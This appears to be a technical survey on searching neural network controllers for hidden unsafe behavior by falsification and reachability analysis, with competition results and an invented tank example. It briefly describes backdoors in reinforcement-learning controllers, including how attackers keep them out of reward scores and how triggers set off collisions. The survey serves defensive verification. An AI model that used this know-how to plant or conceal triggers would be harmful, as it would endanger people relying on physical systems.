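# Searching for hidden unsafe behavior in neural network controllers: falsification and reachability analysis

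## Neural network controllers, safety requirements and hidden behavior

A neural network controller takes measurements of a physical process and outputs a command to control it, such as a motor torque, a valve opening or an acceleration. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning, where it improves by trial and error against a reward, or by having it imitate a controller that already works. Falsification and reachability analysis are two families of methods for checking whether such a controller can drive its process into danger. Falsification runs simulations and guides them toward a run that goes wrong. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the process can reach and checks whether that set includes any dangerous states.

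Nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its weights, so finding hidden unsafe behavior takes special methods. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that deep networks in robots are hard to interpret, cope badly with unfamiliar situations and can fail on slightly altered inputs. A controller can therefore pass every test its engineers run and still act dangerously in a small part of its operating range, either by accident or because someone with access to the training put the behavior there.

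### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Its state, written x, is the list of numbers that determine what it does next: for one car following another, the positions, speeds and accelerations of both. How the state changes depends on the state itself and on the command u, and the plant equation expresses this as

x' = f(x, u),

where x' is the rate of change of x. The controller computes u from x, so plant and controller keep acting on each other. The two together form the closed loop.

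A digital neural network controller receives the current state and computes a command once per control period. The plant then runs under that fixed command until the next update, so the controller cannot react to anything that happens in between. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition for tools that analyze closed loops with neural network controllers. Its twelve benchmark problems have control periods from 0.02 seconds, for a pole balancing on a cart, to 1 second, for a spacecraft approaching another. One of the four competing tools, immrax, handles only continuous feedback, so its results concern a slightly different closed loop from the one in the benchmark.

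Defining a safety question also requires an initial set of starting states, an unsafe set of states the system must never enter, and a time horizon, which is how long after the start the requirement applies. In the competition's cruise control problem, the car ahead starts between positions 90 and 110 and the following car between 10 and 11, both at speeds of 30 or a little more. The car ahead then brakes. A state is unsafe if the gap is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The horizon is 5 seconds.

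### Hidden behavior, planted and accidental

Here, a controller has hidden behavior if it acts quite differently in a small region of inputs, called the trigger region, than it does everywhere around that region.

Hidden behavior that someone plants in a controller is called a backdoor. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives the usual definition for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a backdoored controller resembles a clean one on ordinary inputs but switches to behavior chosen by the attacker when a trigger is present. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) define two quantities that the attacker tries to make small. The first is the average gap between the command the controller gives on triggered inputs and the command the attacker wants there. The second is the average difference in expected reward, on the ordinary task, between the backdoored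 controller and a clean one from the same training method. If this difference is small, engineers can't detect the backdoor from the scores they normally look at. The experiments included a small wheeled robot that crossed an intersection safely until the trigger appeared, then accelerated into a collision.

Ordinary training appears to leave failures in controllers even without an attacker. In the 2026 competition, the reachability tool CORA found violating runs for an airplane controller and for one of two double-pendulum controllers, which the organizers had trained in the ordinary way, by imitation. CORA starts by simulating random runs, and these were enough to find the failures, so the failures cannot have been very small. The results therefore don't show how narrow an accidental failure can get.

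The trigger region lies in the controller's input space, which matters when the inputs include more than the plant's own state. Rathbun and colleagues require triggered inputs to lie entirely outside those that occur in normal operation, so the plant cannot reach the region by itself and someone has to present the trigger to the sensors. Other designs place the trigger in the surroundings. In *PNAct* (2025), a fixed arrangement of five vases sets off unsafe actions, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes attacks triggered by a second agent's actions. Presenting a trigger may be harder outside a simulation. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, call the usual assumption of reliable control over the observations fragile on real robots, which commonly combine several kinds of sensor.

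A search over the plant's starting states covers only the triggers the plant can reach on its own. To cover the others, the analyst has to treat anything an outsider can change as an input signal with its own permitted range.

### A tank with a hidden command

In this invented example, a tank holds water to a level of x meters. The controller updates its command u once per control period and holds it constant until the next update. With time measured in control periods, the level follows x' = 0.1u, so each update takes it from x to exactly x + 0.1u. The level starts between 0 and 9 m, and any level of 9 m or more is unsafe.

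The normal command is u = 5 − x, which moves the level a tenth of the way to 5 m at every update. At 8 m the command is −3 and the next level is 7.7 m. Under this command alone, the level always moves toward 5 m and never crosses it, so no starting level leads to danger.

The hidden behavior occurs when the level is between 7.00 and 7.02 m at an update. The controller then commands u = 25 instead, which raises the level by 2.5 m, to between 9.50 and 9.52 m. The trigger region is 2 cm wide, about 0.2 percent of the range of levels.

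Two starts only 5 cm apart can have very different fates (levels in meters):

| Update | Start at 8.35 | Start at 8.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.350 | 8.400 |
| 1 | 8.015 | 8.060 |
| 2 | 7.714 | 7.754 |
| 3 | 7.442 | 7.479 |
| 4 | 7.198 | 7.231 |
| 5 | 6.978 | 7.008 |
| 6 | 6.780 | 9.508 |

The run from 8.40 m is in the trigger region at update 5 and in the unsafe set one update later. The water in the run from 8.35 m also passes through 7.01 m, but between updates 4 and 5, when the controller takes no measurement, so the unsafe behavior is not triggered.

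Hidden behavior does harm only if the closed loop can reach the trigger region from the initial set, the command given there leads to the unsafe set, and both happen within the horizon. A small change to the tank example can make any of these conditions fail. If the level always started at 6 m or below, it would never reach 7 m, and the controller would never issue the hidden command. If the hidden command were u = 10, the level would jump to about 8 m and then sink back toward 5 m, missing the trigger region on the way down. With a horizon of five updates, the run from 8.40 m counts as safe because it enters the unsafe set at the sixth.

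Whether a network is dangerous therefore also depends on how the system is operated. An operator who starts filling the tank higher, or leaves it running longer, can make a dormant region dangerous without changing the network's weights.

### Stating the requirement in signal temporal logic

"Never reach 9 m" is a simple requirement. Many others involve timing, and a search program needs them in a form that it can evaluate on a recorded run. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Its smallest formulas compare a quantity with a threshold, as in x < 9. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine formulas, and three operators add time, each with an interval [a, b] that starts counting from the moment of evaluation:

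- always[a,b] φ: the formula φ holds at every time from a to b.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at some time from a to b.
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some time from a to b, and φ holds up to that time.

For the tank over six updates, the safety requirement is always[0,6] (x < 9). Operators can also be nested. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same competition's category for falsification tools, includes a model in which a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet. Its requirement has an outer "always", running from 1 to 37 seconds, which contains an "eventually" that contains another "always". Whenever the magnet is further from its target than a set tolerance during that time, a full second in which it stays within the tolerance must begin within the next 2 seconds.

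A run either satisfies such a formula or violates it, and a bare yes or no gives a search nothing to follow. Robustness replaces the answer with a number, positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, whose size gives the margin. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the idea for a related logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, reformulated it for STL. The rules build the number up from the smallest parts of the formula:

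- x < c has robustness c − x, and x > c has robustness x − c.
- "Not φ" has the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two robustness values, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- "Always φ" has the smallest robustness that φ takes anywhere in the interval.
- "Eventually φ" has the largest.

For "φ until ψ", each time in the interval has a value, which is the smaller of ψ's robustness at that time and φ's lowest robustness up to that time. The formula's robustness is the largest of these values. Donzé and Maler count a robustness of exactly zero as satisfaction, which suits thresholds of the form x ≤ c. In the tank, a level of exactly 9 m is unsafe, so zero counts as a violation there.

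The formula "always[0,6] (x < 9) and eventually[0,6] (x < 7.5)" requires the level to stay below 9 m and to fall below 7.5 m at some point. In the run from 8.35 m, the smallest value of 9 − x is 0.65, at the start, and the largest value of 7.5 − x is 0.72, at update 6. The robustness is the smaller of the two, so the run satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.65 m. In the run from 8.40 m, the smallest value of 9 − x is −0.508, at update 6, and the largest value of 7.5 − x is 0.492, at update 5. The robustness is therefore −0.508, a violation by about half a meter.

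Donzé and Maler show that robustness is a margin in the sense that if a signal has robustness r, any other signal that stays less than |r| away from it at every moment gets the same yes or no on the requirement. This guarantee is about signals, not starting states. Hidden behavior occurs where nearby starts stop producing nearby runs. The run from 8.35 m has a margin of 0.65 m and the other start is only 0.05 m away, but by update 6 the two levels are 2.73 m apart, so the theorem does not apply to this pair.

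The robustness value also does not capture near misses in time. Over five updates, the run from 8.40 m has a robustness of +0.60, set by its starting level, even though it violates the requirement one update later. Donzé and Maler proposed a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the requirement changes from satisfied to violated or the reverse.

Another weakness is that the rules for "and" and "or" compare quantities in different units. One requirement in the falsification competition is that if the engine of a car with an automatic gearbox stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". Suppose the engine peaks at 3,100 and the car reaches 37 within those 4 seconds. The engine part contributes +100 and the speed part −2, and the rule for "or"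 returns 100. The run satisfies the requirement because the engine exceeded 3,000, but the result doesn't reflect the excess speed. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, uses a modified robustness to get around this problem.

### Four possible verdicts

An analysis of whether a closed loop can violate its requirement can end with a counterexample, no counterexample after a fixed amount of effort, a proof of safety, or no answer.

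*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) defines a counterexample to a safety requirement as a starting state, an input signal and a time at which the system is in the unsafe set. The tank has no outside input, so its counterexample needs only a starting state and a time, such as "start at 8.40 m, update 6". One genuine counterexample proves that the system violates the requirement, and anyone can run it again.

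A run that violates the requirement is worth repeating, because simulators approximate and software has bugs. CORA recomputes such a run with reachability analysis before it counts the benchmark as falsified. The falsification competition passes submitted inputs through an independent checker, which failed to confirm some of them. The tool FalCAuN, for example, evaluates signals at discrete points and misses what happens in between. In another case, a throttle value just under the permitted limit of 61.2 degrees was rounded to exactly 61.2 in the export file, so the checker rejected inputs that had been valid.

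When a search finds no counterexample within its budget, that result reflects the search at least as much as the system. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification gives no guarantee of correctness in this case. In the competition, each tool gets ten attempts per requirement, with 1,500 simulations per attempt. One requirement is that a car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds, with freely shaped throttle and brake signals. Uniform random sampling failed to find a violation in all ten attempts, while ForeSee succeeded in eight. An engineer using only random testing would have seen up to 15,000 runs without a violation, even though the system can violate its requirement.

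The tank example shows the same thing with far fewer runs. Nine runs starting from 0.5, 1.5, ..., 8.5 m all settle toward 5 m without incident. In the run from 7.5 m, the level at the second update is 7.025 m, half a centimeter above the trigger region.

A system is **proved safe** when a proof covers every start in the initial set, every permitted input and every moment up to the horizon. The proof normally comes from computing an enclosure, a set certain to contain every reachable state, and showing that it doesn't overlap the unsafe set. If the tank starts between 0 and 6 m, one update of the normal command takes it to a level between 0.5 and 5.9 m, so it always stays between 0 and 6 m and can't reach 9 m. This proves safety for two thirds of the starting levels but gives no information about the remaining third.

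Real proofs have similar limits, which are easy to miss in a table of check marks. CORA verified the cart-pole benchmark only after its developers had shrunk the initial set to 40 percent of its width in each of four state variables, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the original volume. Assumptions about outside inputs matter just as much. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, a network advises the pilot once per second and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a permitted set. For one of the four initial climb rates, with the same network and starting states, CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle value, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

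An **unknown** verdict means that the analysis found neither a proof nor a violating run. For the spacecraft docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure grew so fast over the 40-second horizon that it could no longer rule anything out. An unknown verdict may be due entirely to the method. For the tank without its hidden command, adding the range of levels (0 to 9) to the range of possible changes (−0.4 to 0.5) ignores that high levels always come with negative commands. The upper bound after one update is then 9.5 m and the verdict is "unknown", although no level above 8.6 m can occur. With the hidden command, the bound rises to 11.5 m and the verdict is still "unknown", but the tank can actually reach an unsafe level.

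## Searching by simulation for a run that breaks the requirement

Falsification needs only a way to run the system. An analyst picks a starting state and an input signal, simulates the closed loop and records the run. This works even if nobody can inspect the controller's weights or write down equations for the plant. The search tries to minimize robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies its requirement, over all permitted starting states and input signals. A run with negative robustness is a counterexample, and the search can stop once it finds one.

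### The falsification loop

Almost every tool goes through the same steps:

1. Choose a list of numbers that fixes the starting state and the input signal.
2. Simulate the closed loop up to the time horizon.
3. Compute the robustness of the recorded run.
4. If it is negative, report the run. If not, use the results so far to choose the next list and go back to step 2.

The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next list. Analysts judge them by how many simulations they need, because simulations tend to take the most time. ARIsTEO, one of the tools in the yearly falsification competition, is designed for models that take hours to simulate once.

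*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through the loop for the competition requirement AT1, under which a car's speed must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. The car starts at rest, so only the pedal signals vary, the throttle between 0 and 100 and the brake between 0 and 325. The throttle signal runs smoothly through seven values and the brake signal through three, each set evenly spaced over 50 seconds, so ten numbers describe a run. With full throttle at the first three points and everything else at zero, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points and no braking, it reaches 120.2, which breaks the requirement with a robustness of about −0.2.

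Even flat-out driving exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so the violating lists probably all lie close to one corner of the ten-dimensional search space. The pedal positions in the first 20 seconds depend mainly on six of the ten numbers. If each of those six had to fall in the extreme tenth of its range, uniform random sampling would find a violation about once in a million simulations.

### Turning signals into numbers

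An input signal can take any shape, so a search must describe it with finitely many numbers. Kundu and colleagues divide the horizon into k equal intervals and hold each of the m inputs constant within an interval, which gives k × m numbers in addition to the starting state. Using more intervals approximates arbitrary signals more closely but adds numbers to search over. A longer horizon also adds numbers if the intervals stay the same length.

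The 2026 competition had two sets of rules for input signals. Under the free rules, each team chose its own format, as long as the signals stayed within the permitted range and were continuous apart from occasional jumps. Under the fixed rules, the organizers prescribed the shape. For the levitating magnet, whose neural network controller has to follow a reference position between 1 and 3, the fixed rules required exactly three constant segments over 40 seconds, so three numbers determined each run. In a benchmark with a line of five cars, the search sets the first car's throttle and brake in 20 segments each, which makes 40 numbers.

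A search can only find violations caused by inputs that its input format allows, and the choice of format can change how hard the problem is. One gearbox requirement is that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the rules left the input format free, random sampling found a violation in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. When the rules made the pedals jump between constant levels, it found a violation of the same requirement on the same gearbox in all ten attempts, after about 20 simulations on average.

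### Choosing the next run

Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current list and simulates the result. If the robustness fell, the search continues from the new list. If it rose by d, the search still moves there with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that shrinks over time, so the search can escape a local minimum early on and settles later. ATheNA uses this method but minimizes a weighted average of the robustness and a second score that an engineer writes by hand after studying the model. For the magnet, the robustness has a weight of 20 percent, and the hand-written score, which favors a low reference position at 20 seconds, has a weight of 80 percent. For two requirements on gear changes, ATheNA's developers gave the robustness no weight. Gears are whole numbers, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues observe that robustness gets stuck at fixed values such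 as 0.5 on these requirements, so a search has no slope to follow.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of lists from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by robustness. It then shifts and stretches the distribution toward the best ones before drawing the next batch. Over successive batches, the distribution comes to reflect which numbers should change together, for example more throttle with less brake.

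Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness of each untried list and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then simulates a list with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty. ConBO-LS, which competes as part of the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo, first simulates 100 sampled lists and then simulates one at a time. It joins all the requirements on a system with "and", searches for a run that violates the combined requirement, and drops each individual requirement once a run violates it. The toolbox also contains Part-X, which divides the search space into regions and estimates how much of the space violates the requirement.

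Other tools search a surrogate model, which approximates the simulator and takes less computation to run. ARIsTEO simulates the real system once and fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from the last two outputs and two earlier inputs. It searches this formula for a violation and tests any violating input it finds on the real system. If the real system does not violate the requirement, ARIsTEO refits the formula with the new data and searches again. FlexiFal can use either of two surrogates. One is a neural network that predicts the state from the initial state, the input signal and the time, so the tool can use attack algorithms designed to fool neural networks. The other, which FlexiFal used in the competition, is a decision tree that predicts robustness from ranges of the inputs. FlexiFal finds the branch with the lowest predicted robustness and draws its next runs from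 that branch's ranges.

Simulating every proposal on the real system catches false alarms, but it can't make up for behavior missing from the surrogate. The tank's normal update is linear: each level is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.5. A linear formula fitted to normal runs would match them perfectly and predict that no start below 9 m is dangerous. The hidden command would appear in the data only if one of the simulated runs triggered it.

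FalCAuN learns a finite automaton from simulated runs of the system. The automaton is a diagram of states and transitions that reproduces the observed outputs. FalCAuN allows only a few input values at fixed times. For the car, these are throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325, chosen every 2 seconds. A model checker then searches the automaton for a path that breaks the requirement. The same automaton can be used to check several requirements.

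CRLFal chooses the input signal piece by piece while the simulation runs. It uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that takes the current output and returns the next piece of input. After each piece, a monitor calculates how much the behavior so far contributes to a violation, and this number is the reward. Each simulation therefore provides many rewards to learn from, whereas a robustness value for the whole run provides only one.

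GLLMPro leaves the choice to a large language model, which was GPT-5 (August 2025 version) in the competition. It gives the model the requirement, the system's inputs under their original names and the robustness of earlier runs, and requests up to eight new lists. Before simulation, a filter removes lists that are malformed, out of range or already tried. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, which requests one list at a time. Its prompts also describe how the output signals changed over time and which moment determined the robustness value. For the tank run from 8.40 m, this moment would be update 6, when the level reached 9.508 m.

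### Signals in different units

When robustness compares margins in different units, one margin can determine the score regardless of the others. The competition calls this the scale problem. For example, the previous section's requirement limits a car's speed to 35 if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. Whenever the engine exceeds 3,000 by more than 35, the car's speed has no effect on the score, although a violation requires both a speed above 35 and an engine that stays below 3,000.

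ForeSee avoids comparing the two margins by computing a number for one part of the formula at a time and checking the other parts only for true or false. It isn't obvious in advance which part should get the number, so ForeSee treats the formula as a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose a path through it. It runs ten generations of CMA-ES for each choice, then runs more simulations for the choices that have gone well while still trying the others occasionally.

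The competition results give this remedy only modest support. On the engine requirement, ForeSee succeeded in all ten attempts, averaging about 108 simulations. Random sampling also succeeded in all ten, with about 74 simulations under the free rules and 157 under the fixed ones.

The way an engineer writes a requirement can also change its score. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) points out that two logically equivalent formulas can have different robustness. One of its examples is a rule that the speed must stay below 50 if the gear is below 3, and below 200 otherwise. An engineer can write it as "(gear below 3 and speed below 50) or (gear not below 3 and speed below 200)", or as two if-then statements joined by "and". In second gear at a speed of 40, the first version has a robustness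 of 1 and the second has 10. If the speed rises to 45, the second drops to 5, but the first stays at 1 because the gear margin is smaller than the speed margin, so it gives a search no indication that the speed is approaching the limit.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues also tested an additive form of robustness, in which all parts of a formula contribute to the value instead of only the most extreme one. On their benchmarks, the better form depended on the model and the requirement.

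### When the score leads past the danger

Robustness is a poor guide for the search even in the tank example, which has a single signal in a single unit. Over a horizon of six updates, the level in a normal run that starts above 5 m is highest at the start, so the run's robustness is 9 minus the starting level. A search for low robustness that may start anywhere up to 9 m ends up at 9 m. That start is already unsafe, so we learn nothing about the controller from it. We therefore assume that the operators never fill the tank above 8.5 m.

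Six narrow bands of starting levels then lead to the hidden command within the horizon, and runs from these bands score between −0.50 and −0.52. A search that starts at 6.2 m and moves up in steps of 0.5 m, stopping at the limit, misses all of them:

| Start (m) | Robustness | Violating starts skipped since the last run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 2.8 | |
| 6.7 | 2.3 | none |
| 7.2 | 1.8 | 7.000–7.020 |
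| 7.7 | 1.3 | 7.222–7.244 and 7.469–7.494 |
| 8.2 | 0.8 | 7.743–7.771 and 8.048–8.079 |
| 8.5 | 0.5 | 8.387–8.421 |

Every step lowered the score, as intended, and at 8.5 m the search has reached the lowest score of any normal run. A small step back makes the score worse, but simulated annealing might still take it. At a temperature of 0.1, it would accept a move from 8.5 to 8.3 m, which raises the score by 0.2, about 14 percent of the time. But it could only land in a band by luck, because the scores of normal runs contain no information about where the bands are. A start one millimeter outside a band gets exactly the score it would get under the normal command.

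Uniform random sampling does better here than following the score. The six bands together are about 16 cm wide, or 1.9 percent of the permitted starts, so a random search needs about 54 simulations on average. A hundred random starts would find a violation 85 percent of the time. The 100 samples ConBO-LS starts with could therefore matter more on such a problem than the statistical model it builds afterwards.

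However, the success of random sampling depends on the width of the bands. If the trigger region were 0.2 mm wide instead of 2 cm, the bands would also be 100 times narrower, and a search with 1,500 random starts would find a violation only about one time in four.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 competition: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. The organizers added uniform random sampling as a baseline, with the same ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations. The teams ran the experiments on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found. The independent checker then tested whether each input was within the permitted range and broke the requirement, and whether the reported robustness had the right sign.

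The levitating magnet has three requirements. The first, called NN, is the settling requirement from the previous section, with a tolerance of 0.005 plus 3 percent of the reference position. The second raises the 3 percent to 4 percent, which makes a violation harder to find. The third, NNx, keeps the reference between 1.95 and 2.05 and requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 within the first second, return to near 2, and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from second 2 to second 3.

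CC4 concerns the line of five cars. At every moment of the first 65 seconds, the last two cars must, within the next 30 seconds, begin a 5-second stretch in which they stay at least 8 apart. The search controls only the first car, so it can influence the gap between the last two only through the cars in between.

The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations, as Khandait and colleagues report them. A dash means there is no result.

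| Requirement and input rules | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 0 |
| AT1, fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) |
| CC4, free | 0 | 0 | 2 (618) | 8 (523) | 0 |
| CC4, fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (523) | 1 (1,387) |
| NN, free | 10 (39) | 3 (25) | 10 (198) | 10 (73) | 10 (367) |
| NN, fixed | 10 (277) | 10 (129) | 10 (53) | 10 (127) | 10 (76) |
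| NN with 4 percent, free | – | 0 | 0 | 9 (326) | 0 |
| NN with 4 percent, fixed | – | 4 (358) | 1 (305) | 5 (809) | 0 |
| NNx, free | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NNx, fixed | 8 (457) | 10 (142) | 10 (228) | 0 | 10 (144) |

The other tools have results for only some of these problems. On AT1, CRLFal succeeded in all ten attempts with about 31 simulations on average, although its developers had limited it to 100 per attempt. FalCAuN also succeeded in all ten, with 448 simulations each. It had an advantage because full throttle and no brake are among the few values it can choose. GLLMPro needed a single simulation in every attempt. Part-X broke AT1 in all ten attempts after about 35 simulations under the free rules.

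On CC4, CRLFal succeeded eight times with about 44 simulations. FalCAuN reported ten successes, but the independent check did not confirm them.

GLLMPro is the only one of these tools with results for the magnet in the main comparison. Under the fixed rules, it broke NN in all ten attempts with about 158 simulations, which is better than random sampling but slower than ATheNA or ConBO-LS. With the 4 percent tolerance, it was the only tool to succeed in all ten attempts, with about 170 simulations.

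The violations of NN can't be especially rare, since random sampling finds them every time. Under the free rules, random sampling was also faster than every tool in the table that succeeded ten times. By contrast, the inputs that violate AT1 occupy a tiny part of the search space, and random sampling never reached them. ATheNA also failed on AT1, even though its hand-written score rewards the right combination of high throttle and little braking. When the violation is only 0.2 deep, guidance therefore has to be precise as well as point in the right direction.

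The input format again affected the results on NNx. No 2026 tool in the table broke the requirement under the free rules, but random sampling broke it in eight of ten attempts when the input had three constant segments.

The strongest results under the free rules come from the previous year. Khandait (2025) reports in *ARCH-COMP 2025* that FReaK, which did not compete in 2026, succeeded in all ten attempts on each of the five problems. It needed about 5 simulations for AT1, 177 for CC4, 2 for NN, 31 for NN with the 4 percent tolerance and 192 for NNx. FReaK learns a linear surrogate with extra variables that capture some of the nonlinear behavior. It then computes the set of states the surrogate can reach and uses optimization to find the run in that set with the lowest robustness. FReaK was also the only tool in 2025 to break the requirement on a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent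 neural network. Every 2026 entry failed on that benchmark.

Several features of the competition make the tools hard to compare:

- The means cover only the successful attempts, so ARIsTEO's 25 simulations on NN come from three successes and leave out seven failures. The CC4 entry for ConBO-LS seems to break this rule: a single success can't have a mean of 1,387 and a median of 1,500, as the report lists.
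- ConBO-LS had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on a model, which for the car meant ten.
- ATheNA relied on scores that engineers had written after reverse-engineering each model, so its results include human knowledge of the system.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. A tool that succeeds on one attempt in four would still fail all ten about 6 percent of the time. ForeSee broke AT1 in five of ten attempts in 2025 and eight of ten in 2026, and the mean number of simulations it needed to break the engine requirement rose from 57 to 108, although the organizers had not changed the benchmarks.

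The independent check rejected the magnet results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA in both years, but Khandait writes that a manual inspection in 2025 found the rejected inputs to be genuine violations. The developer of the checking program had left the competition, and nobody had time to trace the error. The magnet results of ForeSee and GLLMPro passed the check.

### Language models and familiar benchmarks

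Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements, using a smaller version of GPT-5. It found violations of six of them in a single simulation, which is striking because a numerical optimizer has no earlier results to guide its first run. Ranked against the 2025 competition tools by number of successes and then by mean number of simulations, it came first on 14 of the 21 requirements, although it was limited to 100 simulations per attempt and the other tools had 1,500.

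For AT1, finding the answer on the first try takes little skill. A short script that starts by fixing each pedal at its minimum or maximum would try full throttle without braking within its first four runs. Instead of such a rule of thumb, the language model uses knowledge of what a throttle does. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues inspected the reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, which read: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

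The problem may also have been in the model's training data. The gearbox benchmark has been public since 2015, and reports on the competition have been online since 2017. The latest reports print ATheNA's hand-written scores, which for AT1 amount to "high throttle, low brake", so models trained after those reports came out may have had the answer in their training data.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-5 nano, prompts that listed the ten numbers only by position, without the names of the signals or the requirement. It needed about 25 simulations to break AT1 and failed in one attempt out of ten. With the names and the formula, it needed 1.4 simulations and always succeeded. The experiment doesn't show whether the model remembered the benchmark or worked out the answer, because the names "throttle" and "brake" would help it do either.

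The failures are some evidence that the model was not recalling solutions from memory. LLM-Falsifier broke NN in only one attempt out of ten, after 97 simulations, and it never broke two of the gear-change requirements. These benchmarks are as public as AT1, so a model that simply recalled solutions should have done better on them. They are also the benchmarks whose signal names suggest no obvious strategy, which fits the explanation that the model reasons from everyday physics.

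Neither explanation fits NNx. LLM-Falsifier broke its requirement in the first simulation of every attempt, even with prompts that contained neither names nor the requirement. ConBO-LS, which works in the same toolbox with the same smooth signals, failed in all ten attempts. The two should have faced the same problem, so a gap this large may come from a difference in the experimental set-up. A comparison with chance is also missing. The paper lists random sampling as unsuccessful on NNx, but Khandait states that the organizers never ran it there under the free rules.

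Everyday physics can mislead a search for hidden behavior. A language model given the requirement that the tank stay below 9 m would presumably start it at 8.5 m, the highest level allowed, which is also where the numerical search ends up. Nothing in the words "water level" suggests that starting at 8.40 m is dangerous and starting at 8.50 m is not.

Testing on an unpublished plant with meaningful signal names would show whether memory of the benchmarks helps, since everyday physics would still be useful there but that memory would not. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested only the public benchmarks, as did the developers of GLLMPro in the competition.

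## Using the network's gradients and activations to guide the search

The tools in the previous section treat the controller as a black box that turns measurements into commands. An analyst who has the network's weights can also calculate its gradients, which show how a small change in a measurement would change the command, and record its activations, which are the outputs of its individual units during a run.

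Research on guiding the search with the network's gradients and activations is fairly sparse, and most of it dates from 2018 to 2022. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) lists only a few early attempts to falsify systems with neural network controllers, and some of those attempts assume access to the internals of the controller or the plant.

### How a run responds to a small change in its start

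Let ξ(x, t) be the state at time t of a run that starts in state x. Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, define the sensitivity of this run to a change v in its starting state as

Φ(x, v, t) = ξ(x + v, t) − ξ(x, t),

which is the gap at time t between the changed run and the original one. Inverse sensitivity goes the other way: it is the change in the starting state that produces a desired gap at time t.

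For small changes, an analyst can calculate both by differentiating through the controller and the plant, one control period at a time. In the tank, raising the level by 1 cm lowers the normal command by 0.01, so the next level is only 0.9 cm higher. Each update multiplies this difference by 0.9, so 0.9⁶ = 0.531 of it remains after six updates. To raise the level at update 6 by 1 cm, the tank has to start 1.88 cm higher. With several state variables, each factor becomes a matrix, and the analyst multiplies the matrices along the run.

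This calculation reflects only what happens in the run itself. It predicts that starting at 8.40 m instead of 8.35 m raises the level at update 6 by 2.7 cm. The actual difference is 2.73 m, because only the higher start triggers the hidden command. The derivative at 8.35 m would be the same if the hidden command did not exist.

A network made of continuous units can't jump from one command to another, so its command would have to climb from about −2 to 25 over a short range of levels at the edge of the trigger region. If this range were 1 mm wide, a gap between two levels inside it would grow about 2,700-fold in one update. But a search would detect this growth only if one of its runs landed in that millimeter. Elsewhere outside the trigger region, the units that produce the hidden command are inactive or cancel each other out, so together they contribute nothing to the gradient.

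### Steering a run toward a chosen state

NeuralExplorer searches for a run that reaches a chosen target state at a chosen time. It uses inverse sensitivity, the change in a run's starting state needed to produce a given change in its state at time t. Goyal and Duggirala train a neural network to predict this change from 30 or 50 simulated runs instead of differentiating, so the method works even without the controller's weights. Each training example consists of the gap between two runs' starting states and the gap between their states at time t. The search simulates a run from a random start and measures its distance from the target. It shifts the start by the change the trained network predicts will close this distance, and simulates again.

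Two of the 14 test systems had neural network controllers. For a car that has to climb a hill, the average relative error was 8 to 22 percent after one iteration, depending on the target, and 3 to 12 percent after five. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the error fell from 10–67 percent to 2–13 percent.

Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) attribute the remaining error to NeuralExplorer's poor predictions of very small changes. A search needs small changes when it is close to the target. Their tool, NExG, trains only on runs that start within 0.01 of each other. It predicts only the direction of the change, and the search sets the length.

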